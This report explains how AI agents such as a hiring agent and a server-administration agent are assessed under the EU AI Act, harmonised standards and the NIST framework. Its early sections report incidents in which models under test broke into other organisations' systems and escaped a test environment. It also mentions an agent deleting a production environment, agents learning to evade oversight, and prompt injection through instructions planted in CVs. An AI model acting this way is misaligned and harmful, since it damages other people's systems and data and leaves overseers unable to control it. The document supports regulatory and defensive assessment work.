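The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run evaluations, request access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded companies that it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

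The first test came from incidents in which models under evaluation entered real companies' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes requests about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's intrusions into three organisations. The AI Office sent them after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

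Lawyers disagree on whether the powers apply to a model that is still in testing. The Commission holds that the duties run from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objects that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, which makes its use against unreleased models uncertain. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports both views. It also reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. The uncertainty matters less for the two example agents, which would normally run on released models.

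The AI Office has exclusive power over an agent, as opposed to a model, mainly where the same company or group made both. If the retailer or a software vendor builds the agent on someone else's model, national authorities supervise the agent. The AI Office could still affect the agent indirectly, because a recall of the model would stop every agent that runs on it. The assessor should ask the company what happens to half-finished server maintenance if the model suddenly becomes unavailable.

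### When the rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, sets the current dates when the rules for high-risk systems start to apply. It delayed the original dates mainly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow did not exist yet.

| Rules | Apply from | Hiring agent | Server agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans (Article 5) | 2 February 2025; the two newest, 2 December 2026 | Yes | Yes |
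| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement, 2 August 2026 | Model provider only | Model provider only |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026; marking of content by older systems, 2 December 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes | Normally no |
| High-risk products | 2 August 2028 | No | No |

A hiring agent already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk requirements until its provider substantially modifies it. Cooley notes that the exemption applies to a type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards. The retailer could therefore buy an agent in 2028 that nobody has had to check against the high-risk requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A certificate issued in the meantime should state whether the agent meets those requirements or is exempt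 because its design was already on the market. Systems meant for use by public bodies must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Whether the old definitions are enough

The two examples support the European Commission's view that the Act's existing definitions cover agents. The whole procedure worked for both without a definition of "agent", and under the draft guidelines, an agent split into parts is assessed by what the parts do together.

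Critics object mainly that the Act fits agents poorly, not that it fails to cover them. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems but note that they aren't necessarily high-risk. They argue that the Act rests on three tacit assumptions: AI systems have clear boundaries, their risks are fairly stable, and the companies involved have well-defined roles. The first two hold less well for the server agent, because its boundary and risk change whenever an administrator adds a credential, while its legal class stays the same. The third holds less well for the office assistant that starts ranking applicants, because a customer can become a provider without noticing.

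The critics have the stronger argument about agents with privileged access, but a legal definition of "agent" would not fix the problem, because it would put the server agent and a harmless calendar assistant in the same category. It would be more useful to add systems that can destroy or expose other people's data to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Commission reviews that list every year and can add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if they meet the Act's conditions. Its work on agents is still at an earlier stage. It has invited tenders for evaluating their safety and security, and in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as one possible subject for the Forum's future advice.

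## Checking a high-risk agent against the EU AI Act's requirements

The hiring agent is high-risk, so the assessor checks it against Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which bind the provider, and Articles 26 and 27, which bind the deployer. If a software vendor built the agent and the retailer bought it, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended parts of Articles 10, 11 and 27 but did not change the wording of the other six.

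Most of these articles require a process or a document. Few set a level that the agent has to reach.

| Article | Subject | Measure or threshold in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | None; the provider sets its own thresholds before testing |
| 10 | Data | None; data must be "sufficiently representative" |
| 11 | Technical documentation | A list of minimum contents |
| 12 | Logging | Minimum contents, but only for remote biometric identification |
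| 13 | Instructions to deployers | A list of minimum contents |
| 14 | Human oversight | Two people must confirm a remote biometric identification; no figure for other uses |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | None; the provider declares the accuracy it achieved |
| 26 | Deployer's duties | Deployers must keep logs for at least six months |
| 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | A list of minimum contents |

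The six-month period for keeping logs is the only figure that applies to the hiring agent. For everything else, the assessor has to find out what level the vendor chose and judge whether its reasons are good.

### Risks, data and documentation

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's official text of the Act, requires the vendor to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the agent's life. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as covering interaction with other AI systems. The vendor's risk file should therefore cover instructions planted in a CV and messages from an applicant's own AI assistant. The assessor can use the action inventory as a checklist, since each action needs an identified risk, a measure against it and an estimate of the risk that remains. If the retailer hires 16-year-olds for weekend shifts, the vendor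 must also consider how the agent affects minors.

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who decides, so the vendor judges it first. But the vendor must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which means setting the pass mark before seeing the results. Suppose the vendor decided in March that at most one rejection in 1,000 may go to the wrong applicant, and tests in April found three. It can't raise the limit to five in May and report a pass. The assessor should ask for dated records of the thresholds.

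A limit of one in 1,000 may still be too high, because at 300 applications a week the retailer could misdirect a rejection about once a month. The assessor's best argument for a lower limit is that Article 9 requires the vendor to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and it is clearly feasible to check the recipient's address against the application before sending.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A vendor that trained a ranking model on a retailer's past hiring decisions must examine those decisions for bias. If the vendor built the agent on another company's language model, it has probably never seen that model's training data. Under the amended Article 25, the vendor and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical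 access the vendor needs to comply. A general description of the training data reveals little about how the agent ranks applicants for shop work, so test results on realistic applications, broken down by group, are better evidence.

EU privacy law normally bars the vendor from using the data it needs to break results down by ethnic origin. The new Article 4a lets the vendor use this data to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, provided the vendor restricts access and deletes the data afterwards. Age data does not have this special protection, so the vendor doesn't need Article 4a to check whether the agent ranks older applicants too low. Neither article defines how large a difference between groups counts as bias.

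Article 11 requires technical documentation before the agent goes on the market. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include how the system interacts with outside software and other AI systems, so the action inventory fits there. But the vendor can only document the agent as sold, because the retailer issues the logins later. Since July, small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form, which outside assessors working under the Act must accept. A private certifier that wants more detail must require it by contract.

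### Logs and instructions

Article 12 requires the agent to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. For an agent that acts in many steps, the log should let an assessor reconstruct how the agent got from a CV to a rejection. To allow this, the log must include the version of the CV the agent read, the text the model received, each tool call and its result, and any human intervention. An assessor could not tell from an entry such as "candidate 212 rejected, 14:03" whether the CV contained a planted instruction. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act.

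At 300 applications a week, six months of logs cover about 7,800 applications. The retailer may need to keep the logs longer, because the Act also requires a retention period suited to the agent's purpose and a rejected applicant may complain after six months. Privacy law limits how long the retailer can keep them.

Article 13 requires the vendor to supply instructions that cover the agent's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, the oversight measures and how to collect logs. The article does not list credentials, but excessive access is a foreseeable source of risk, so the instructions should specify which credentials the vendor used in testing and which ones the agent must not receive. If the vendor tested the agent with one mailbox and the retailer connects it to the whole mail server, the test results no longer describe the agent in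 use. Article 26 obliges the retailer to follow the instructions, so a limit on credentials in them would bind the retailer. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to a legal limit on an agent's access, and it applies only if the vendor chooses to include it.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the vendor to build the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

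Melanie Fink's 2026 chapter on Article 14 groups these requirements by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). A recruiter can approve every ranking even when none of these requirements is met. If a manager wants the vacancy filled by Friday, the recruiter may not feel free to reject the whole ranking. If the screen shows a score of 71 without reasons, the recruiter can't tell whether the agent misread the CV. At two minutes per application, checking 300 a week takes ten hours, which the retailer has to schedule and pay for.

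A record of approvals is therefore poor evidence of oversight. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium site, asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician saw and which model version produced the recommendation. The retailer should be able to show the same for its recruiters' decisions. A trial in which recruiters review rankings with known errors would be better evidence still, because it would show whether they catch the errors.

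Agents are harder to understand because an error may occur several steps before the output. The agent might misread an employment date, calculate two years of experience instead of twelve, and then rank the candidate correctly for the wrong figure. A recruiter who sees only the ranking will miss the error, but having to read every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. The vendor therefore has to choose which steps to show, and the assessor should ask how it chose. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could teach an agent to evade oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people.

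### Stopping an agent that has already acted

Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". This works well for a machine that does harm only while it is moving, but an agent's actions continue to have effects after it stops. If the hiring agent sends a rejection every two seconds, it can reject 240 applicants in eight minutes. A recruiter who notices the mistake after ten minutes is too late to stop any of those emails. The retailer can write again to apologise, though some applicants may already have accepted other jobs. Payments pose the same problem. An instant euro transfer reaches the recipient within about ten seconds, and after that the payer depends on the recipient or the banks to get the money back.

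Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. If the recruiter stops the agent after it has offered the same interview slot to two candidates but before it withdraws one of the offers, both candidates will turn up. The vendor therefore has to define a safe state for each kind of task and specify what happens to queued messages and background programs. In the laboratory study described earlier, a stop that ended only the conversation with the model would have left one agent's two endless background programs running.

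A delay before irreversible actions makes the stop button far more useful. If the mail tool held rejections for 24 hours, a recruiter could cancel a faulty batch, and the retailer would lose little by waiting. Delaying interview bookings would cause more problems because slots fill up, and a booking is easier to undo than a rejection.

Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks. It requires the vendor to build in oversight measures that match the system's risks and autonomy, or to identify such measures for the retailer to implement. It doesn't expressly require a delay, or any chance to intervene before an irreversible action, but an assessor can reasonably argue that a stop button that can't prevent the main harm fails the oversight requirement. Because the text doesn't settle the point, a private certificate should require the delay explicitly.

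### "As appropriate and proportionate"

The vendor has to enable overseers to do these things only "as appropriate and proportionate". This qualifier leaves open whether a person must approve each rejection or may check a sample afterwards, how many actions one person can supervise, and how quickly a stop must take effect. The vendor makes these choices first, and an authority or court may review them later.

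Oversight has to be commensurate with "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a vendor that gives its agent more freedom should have to provide more oversight. Saved labour is not one of these factors, though a vendor could argue that approving every email is disproportionate because the retailer bought the agent to avoid that work.

That argument still doesn't produce a number. The Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. It has no similar rule for recruitment, so an assessor can't fail the hiring agent under Article 14 merely because nobody approves each rejection. Privacy law may be stricter. Nannini and colleagues point to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that significantly affect a person if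 they are based solely on automated processing. A retailer that lets the agent reject people without real human involvement must qualify for one of that article's exceptions.

### Who takes the blame

A recruiter who nominally supervises the agent may be held responsible for mistakes that nobody in that position could have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to the Act and argues that there is no evidence that human oversight works. Fink's chapter makes a more limited point and cautions against assuming that a human in the loop is enough to make decisions safer or fairer.

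The main reply is that the Act places its duties on companies. The vendor must design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively, and under Article 26 the retailer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) treat the company as the deployer, not employees who act under its instructions and control, so the recruiter does not become a deployer by using the agent.

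The reply is correct about the law, but the law protects the recruiter less well in practice, because the vendor may meet part of its duty by identifying measures for the retailer to carry out. A manual could require a recruiter to "verify every ranking" without providing the reasons, the time or the delay needed to do so. When something goes wrong, the vendor can cite the manual and the retailer can blame the recruiter. The assessor can guard against this by asking the vendor to demonstrate that someone can do each task the manual assigns to a person at the expected workload. If nobody can, the design is at fault, and the vendor should not be able to resolve the problem by adding another instruction to the manual.

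### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring these levels (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The vendor must declare the system's accuracy figures in the instructions.

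It is not obvious what such a figure should count, because the retailer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed and so has no complete list of right answers. The retailer can measure agreement with human recruiters, but an agent could score well by copying their prejudices. Errors also accumulate over several steps. If the agent takes four steps per application and gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 12 of the 300 applications each week will contain at least one error. Because a vendor could still truthfully advertise "99% accuracy" for each step, the assessor should ask for the error rate of the complete task, with separate figures for consequential errors such as wrong rejections.

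Gardhouse and colleagues consider accuracy, consistency and robustness poor proxies for how well an agent does its job, though robustness comes closest. They describe Anthropic's trials in which Claude managed an office vending machine. With better models and oversight tools, its performance improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is a reason to test the hiring agent with the retailer's own vacancies and recruiters, since a good result at the vendor's office may not carry over.

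Article 15(4) covers robustness, meaning resilience to errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. Relevant tests would check how the agent responds when a calendar goes offline during a booking or an applicant submits two different CVs.

Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires the system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. (Nannini and colleagues cite this provision as 15(4).) The description fits prompt injection, although the article doesn't mention it. An applicant may submit a CV but isn't authorised to give the agent instructions. The vendor should therefore show what happens when CVs contain instructions to the agent, and which limits on the agent's access still hold if the model follows them. The article sets no acceptable success rate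 for attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an agent that is a product covered by that law and meets its conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The July amendments repeat this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The assessor should check that the manufacturer's declaration covers attacks through the text the agent reads, not only encrypted connections and software updates.

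### The retailer's own duties

A well-designed agent can still fail because of how the retailer uses it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs they control. The retailer must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the vendor immediately, then the authorities.

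The assessor can check most of this with ordinary records, such as training certificates, work schedules, monitoring reports and a sample of logs from six months ago. The assessor should also ask who may suspend the agent outside working hours. Article 26 sets no monitoring interval, so a retailer could claim to comply while reviewing results only once a quarter, after the agent has processed about 3,900 applications. If existing staff apply for new posts through the agent, the retailer must inform them and their representatives before putting it into use.

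Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be harmed and how, what oversight they have arranged, and what they will do if harm occurs. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for certain credit and insurance purposes. The retailer is normally exempt, but a city council that bought the same agent would have to do the assessment. A council can now reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. Article 27 doesn't define an acceptable result, so a completed form shows only that the council considered the risks.

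### Telling the people the agent contacts

Rules on informing people come partly from Article 50's transparency duties, which already apply. The vendor has to design the agent to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

According to the European Commission (2026), an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A rejection email could begin, "An AI agent sent you this message for the retailer." A hidden watermark, a vague reference to an "assistant" or a notice only in the terms and conditions is not enough. No notice is needed if a recruiter properly reviews the text and sends it as the applicant's main contact, but one is still needed if the recruiter could review the text and doesn't.

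The server agent may be partly exempt because, under the guidelines, trained staff who knowingly use an internal IT assistant are assumed to know that it is an AI. The exemption wouldn't cover customers who write to the company's support address.

Informing third parties is difficult because an agent can choose new contacts as it works. Suppose the retailer lets the hiring agent check references. A former manager has left, so the agent finds a colleague on the company's website and writes to them instead. The vendor could not have listed that colleague in advance. The European Commission acknowledges the problem and expects such an agent to be designed "at the architecture level" to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. For email, the mail tool can add the notice to every message, so disclosure doesn't depend on what the model writes. The assessor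 has to check every other tool that could contact someone, including calendar invitations, web forms and telephone calls.

Disclosure becomes less certain when the applicant also uses an agent. The hiring agent may identify itself correctly to the applicant's assistant, which then tells its user only that "the interview is on Tuesday". The guidelines cover chains of agents that end with a person, but not exchanges between machines whose output is not intended to reach a person. The vendor controls only its own agent. As one technical option, the guidelines mention a digital wallet with verifiable statements of an agent's identity and authority, which other software could read. The wallet would help the applicant's assistant recognise the hiring agent, but could not ensure that the assistant tells the applicant.

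Article 50 also doesn't cover people whom the agent affects but doesn't contact. Article 26(11) partly fills this gap by requiring the retailer to tell applicants that a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them. It doesn't specify when or how, but the sensible place is the application form, before anyone submits a CV. This notice can be combined with the one under Article 50. Article 86 may also let a rejected applicant ask the retailer to explain the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. The AI Act doesn't entitle a referee to either notice if the agent only reads their name and telephone number in a CV.

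## Who checks conformity under the EU AI Act, and against which standards

The hiring agent's vendor chooses most of the levels that the agent has to reach under Articles 9 to 15, and normally also checks whether the agent reaches them. Under Article 43, who carries out the conformity assessment depends on the type of high-risk system.

| Agent | Who checks it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Hiring agent, or another use in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider (Annex VI) |
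| Agent that identifies people by their faces, or another biometric use in point 1 | A notified body (Annex VII), unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications and chooses to check the agent itself |
| Agent that sets the dose on an infusion pump | Whoever checks the pump under medical-device law |
| Server agent | Nobody |

A notified body is an outside assessor that an EU state has designated to check products under EU law. A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the Commission's request, that translates a law's requirements into technical specifications.

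### The vendor's own check

Self-assessment follows the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. The vendor checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the agent meets the high-risk requirements. It also checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. If all these checks pass, the vendor signs an EU declaration of conformity, registers the agent in the EU database and adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software.

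On most high-risk agents, the CE mark is the provider's own declaration and doesn't mean that an authority has tested the agent. A retailer can tell whether a notified body did the assessment, because Article 48 requires that body's identification number to follow the mark. A provider that signs a false declaration risks fines and a recall, but authorities normally find out only after the agent is in use.

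The Act's preamble describes self-assessment as suitable for an initial phase because certifiers had limited experience with AI outside regulated products. Article 43 lets the Commission extend notified-body checks to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. The hiring agent could therefore eventually need an outside assessor.

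The server agent needs no assessment or declaration and gets no mark under the AI Act, although similar agents have already caused serious damage. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and triggered a 13-hour regional outage. If a maker sells the server agent as a program to install, it will need a CE mark under the Cyber Resilience Act once that law's main requirements apply. This mark looks the same as the AI Act's CE mark, so the buyer has to read the declaration to see which law the mark refers to.

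### When an outsider has to check

Suppose a security company sells an agent that searches camera images for people on a watch list. Because this is a biometric use, the company may assess the agent itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, which the Commission writes when standards are missing. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the agent. If the police or immigration authorities will use the agent, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

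Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the company's quality management system and the agent's technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, demand further tests or run its own, and, as a last resort, examine the model. It also audits the company periodically after issuing a certificate. This procedure is much closer to what a buyer expects from certification, but the certificate, like other product certificates, does not cover the customer's credentials.

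When an agent is part of a regulated product, the maker follows the conformity assessment procedure for that product. The maker of the infusion pump goes through the medical-device assessment, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements, so the maker doesn't need a separate AI assessment.

Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products. The body can renew it after a reassessment, and must suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct this in time. An agent's model may change several times a year, so a certificate that hasn't expired may no longer describe the agent in use.

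EU states have been slow to set up the system for outside checks. The European Parliament and Council gave this as another reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The security company can look for a notified body designated under the AI Act in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies. A body designated only for medical devices could not assess the camera agent under Annex VII.

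### What a presumption of conformity is worth

Providers don't have to follow harmonised standards, but once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which must show that the system does not comply. The presumption therefore helps the hiring agent's vendor even though no outsider checks the agent before sale.

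Under Article 42(2), a system with a certificate or statement of conformity from a recognised scheme under the EU Cybersecurity Act is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, but only as far as the certificate or statement covers them. If the certifier tested the login and the encryption but did not test the agent on a CV containing planted instructions, the presumption does not cover prompt injection. The assessor should ask for the list of tests before accepting the certificate.

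### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that write European standards, adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the remaining standards as in development. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025, then by August 2025.

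CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for public comment, defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations. An agent that ranks applicants quickly and pleases every recruiter could therefore have poor quality under the draft if it didn't meet those requirements.

Under the draft, a provider must identify the legal requirements that apply, write a strategy for meeting them, and assign responsibility to competent people. Its clauses cover an AI system from design and testing to monitoring after sale, as well as suppliers, changes to the system and reports of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights are at stake, including, in this case, job applicants.

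For the hiring agent, the assessor could use the standard to ask who at the vendor decides what to do when the language model's supplier releases a new version, or how a rejected applicant's complaint reaches the developers. The vendor needs working procedures for both. The standard sets no limit on how often the agent may rank someone wrongly.

The presumption covers only Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must contain, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), the basic duty to have up-to-date technical documentation. It doesn't cover the rules on what that documentation must contain. An authority could accept the vendor's whole quality management system and still find that nobody can effectively oversee the hiring agent, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything".

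An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act, because the Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the Act's. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard may not let the provider choose from a list of controls, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 does.

### The standards still in draft

The standards that deal with the agent itself are further behind. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

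| Draft | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Open for comment in Lithuania from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and in Germany from 11 September to 11 November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (Article 12) | Sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (Article 13) | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight (Article 14) | Open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026 |
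| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Open for comment in Lithuania from 15 May to 14 July 2026 |

The parts of prEN 18229 have been renumbered, so an assessor who finds "prEN 18229-2" in a vendor's file should check which version it refers to. Nannini and colleagues worked from drafts of January 2026, in which part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg list from July, shows logging, transparency and human oversight as separate parts. It includes no general standard for accuracy and robustness, only methods for measuring the accuracy of particular kinds of system, such as image or language processing. The list covers only major projects, so work on a general standard may be continuing under another number.

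The other standards may take roughly as long as EN 18286, which the Commission cited almost nine months after its comment period ended on 22 January 2026. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management and oversight standards between spring and summer 2027, a few months before the rules apply to a new hiring agent. The vendor would have to design the agent before knowing the standards' final text.

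CEN and CENELEC have introduced a faster way to approve standards. Normally, their national members comment and vote on a draft, the committee revises it, and the members then vote formally on the revised draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets a draft skip the second vote if it passes the first, with the committee addressing the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and Nannini and colleagues report that it applies to six of the most delayed drafts.

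Because of the shortcut, a national member that notices a gap in the rules for agents faces a difficult choice. It can vote for the draft and comment on the gap, but the first edition may still have the gap. Voting against the draft may help delay a standard that companies already need.

### Whether the drafts deal with agents

The Future Society's forecast that the standards would not fully address risks from agents predates the drafts released for comment in 2026. Gardhouse and Oueslati, who work there, said in May 2026 that the standards should prioritize explaining how people can oversee autonomous agents, how to manage personal data that an agent keeps collecting in new contexts, and how to measure accuracy and robustness in open-ended tasks with no single right answer. They also warn that a stop button may act too late or leave the agent with no clear "safe state".

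The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, addresses several of these problems. According to the table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, it has clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Other clauses cover reversing an output, moving to a safe state and testing for automation bias. The draft also sets conditions for leaving oversight measures to the deployer, which could help the recruiter whose manual requires them to "verify every ranking".

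So the forecast looks too pessimistic about the subjects the oversight standard would cover, but it could still be right about the solutions. For example, a clause on cases where intervention is infeasible might require the hiring agent's vendor to hold rejections for 24 hours, or it might let the vendor document why a delay is impractical and proceed without one.

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, leaves the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) says the draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Nannini and colleagues add that the provider must consider the system's autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying risks. The vendor could still decide that one misdirected rejection in 1,000 is acceptable. If the Commission cites the standard without restrictions, an authority that disagrees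 may have to show why the vendor's limit breaches Article 9.

The logging provisions in CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suit agents fairly well. One clause covers continually reassessing which events to log, which works better than a fixed list for an agent that gains tools over time. The events to log include those that indicate a possible substantial modification and those that help the deployer monitor the system. The draft's technical basis is ISO/IEC 24970, an international logging standard that had reached its final draft by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

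Privileged access falls mainly under prEN 18282. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026) describes its scope as organisational and technical measures for the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, including measures against vulnerabilities specific to AI. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft flags open-ended code execution as a risk, which would include an agent with shell access. They also argue that access limits must be set outside the model. An instruction such as "never delete backups" works only if the model follows it, whereas a cloud account can block the deletion whatever the model outputs.

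Their paper is well informed but not independent. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists two of the co-authors, Piercosma Bisconti and Enrico Panai, as chair and convenor among those involved in the logging standard. Confidentiality rules also kept the paper from quoting most of the drafts, so much of what it expects them to contain is inferred from the Act. For example, it reasons that if Article 15 requires cybersecurity and an agent can call tools, the standard has to cover the agent's privileges. The committee may not have drawn the same conclusion in its draft.

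The two sides disagree less than the forecast suggests. Nannini and colleagues accept that the standards only partly address the problems specific to agents, and that recent surveys of attacks on agents were published too late to inform the cybersecurity drafts they saw. They argue that a standard can cover agents without naming them, as the Act does, whereas Gardhouse and Oueslati want the committee to address agents explicitly. The oversight draft supports Nannini and colleagues, because it covers actions too fast for a person to oversee and doesn't need a category called "agent" to do so. Their argument is weaker for data, because the relevant draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets. When the hiring agent looks up a referee's former colleague, it collects personal data that were in no dataset when the vendor tested the agent.

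None of these standards will bind the server agent's maker, because they support the Act's rules for high-risk systems. An assessor can still draw on them for a private certificate, which could require the server agent to meet the clauses on safe states or code execution. Meeting those clauses would not create a legal presumption of conformity.

### The dispute over how the standards are written

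Outsiders have had little chance to check these claims. Working drafts are confidential until the comment stage, when DIN sells them from €105.20 for the oversight draft and €173.40 for the bilingual risk management draft. National standards bodies choose the experts who write the texts. Smith notes that seventeen partner organisations can also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of equality bodies.

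In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-governmental organisation, complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The organisation argued that the Commission had not done enough to make private standard-setting bodies work transparently, inclusively and accountably.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standard-setters accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the substance of finished standards. It also notes efforts to include more civil society organisations. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standard-setters' procedures more transparent, and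 added several suggestions.

The Commission has some influence over the standards because it can refuse to cite a text that doesn't match the Act. Its officials also observe the committee's meetings, though they don't draft the standards. The narrow presumption for EN 18286 is consistent with a review of individual provisions. Such a review can establish whether a standard covers Article 14, but people who have worked with agents may be more likely to notice that a particular stop procedure would fail. They need to see the draft while the committee can still change it, and under the shortcut their comments may have to wait for the second edition. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so the Commission and the standard-setters can decide how much to change.

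## Assessing the agent with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't cover the server agent, so the assessor needs other guidance on its administrator rights. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has no high-risk class, so the assessor can apply all of it to the agent, but it sets no minimum standard for the agent to meet.

### Four functions and 72 outcomes

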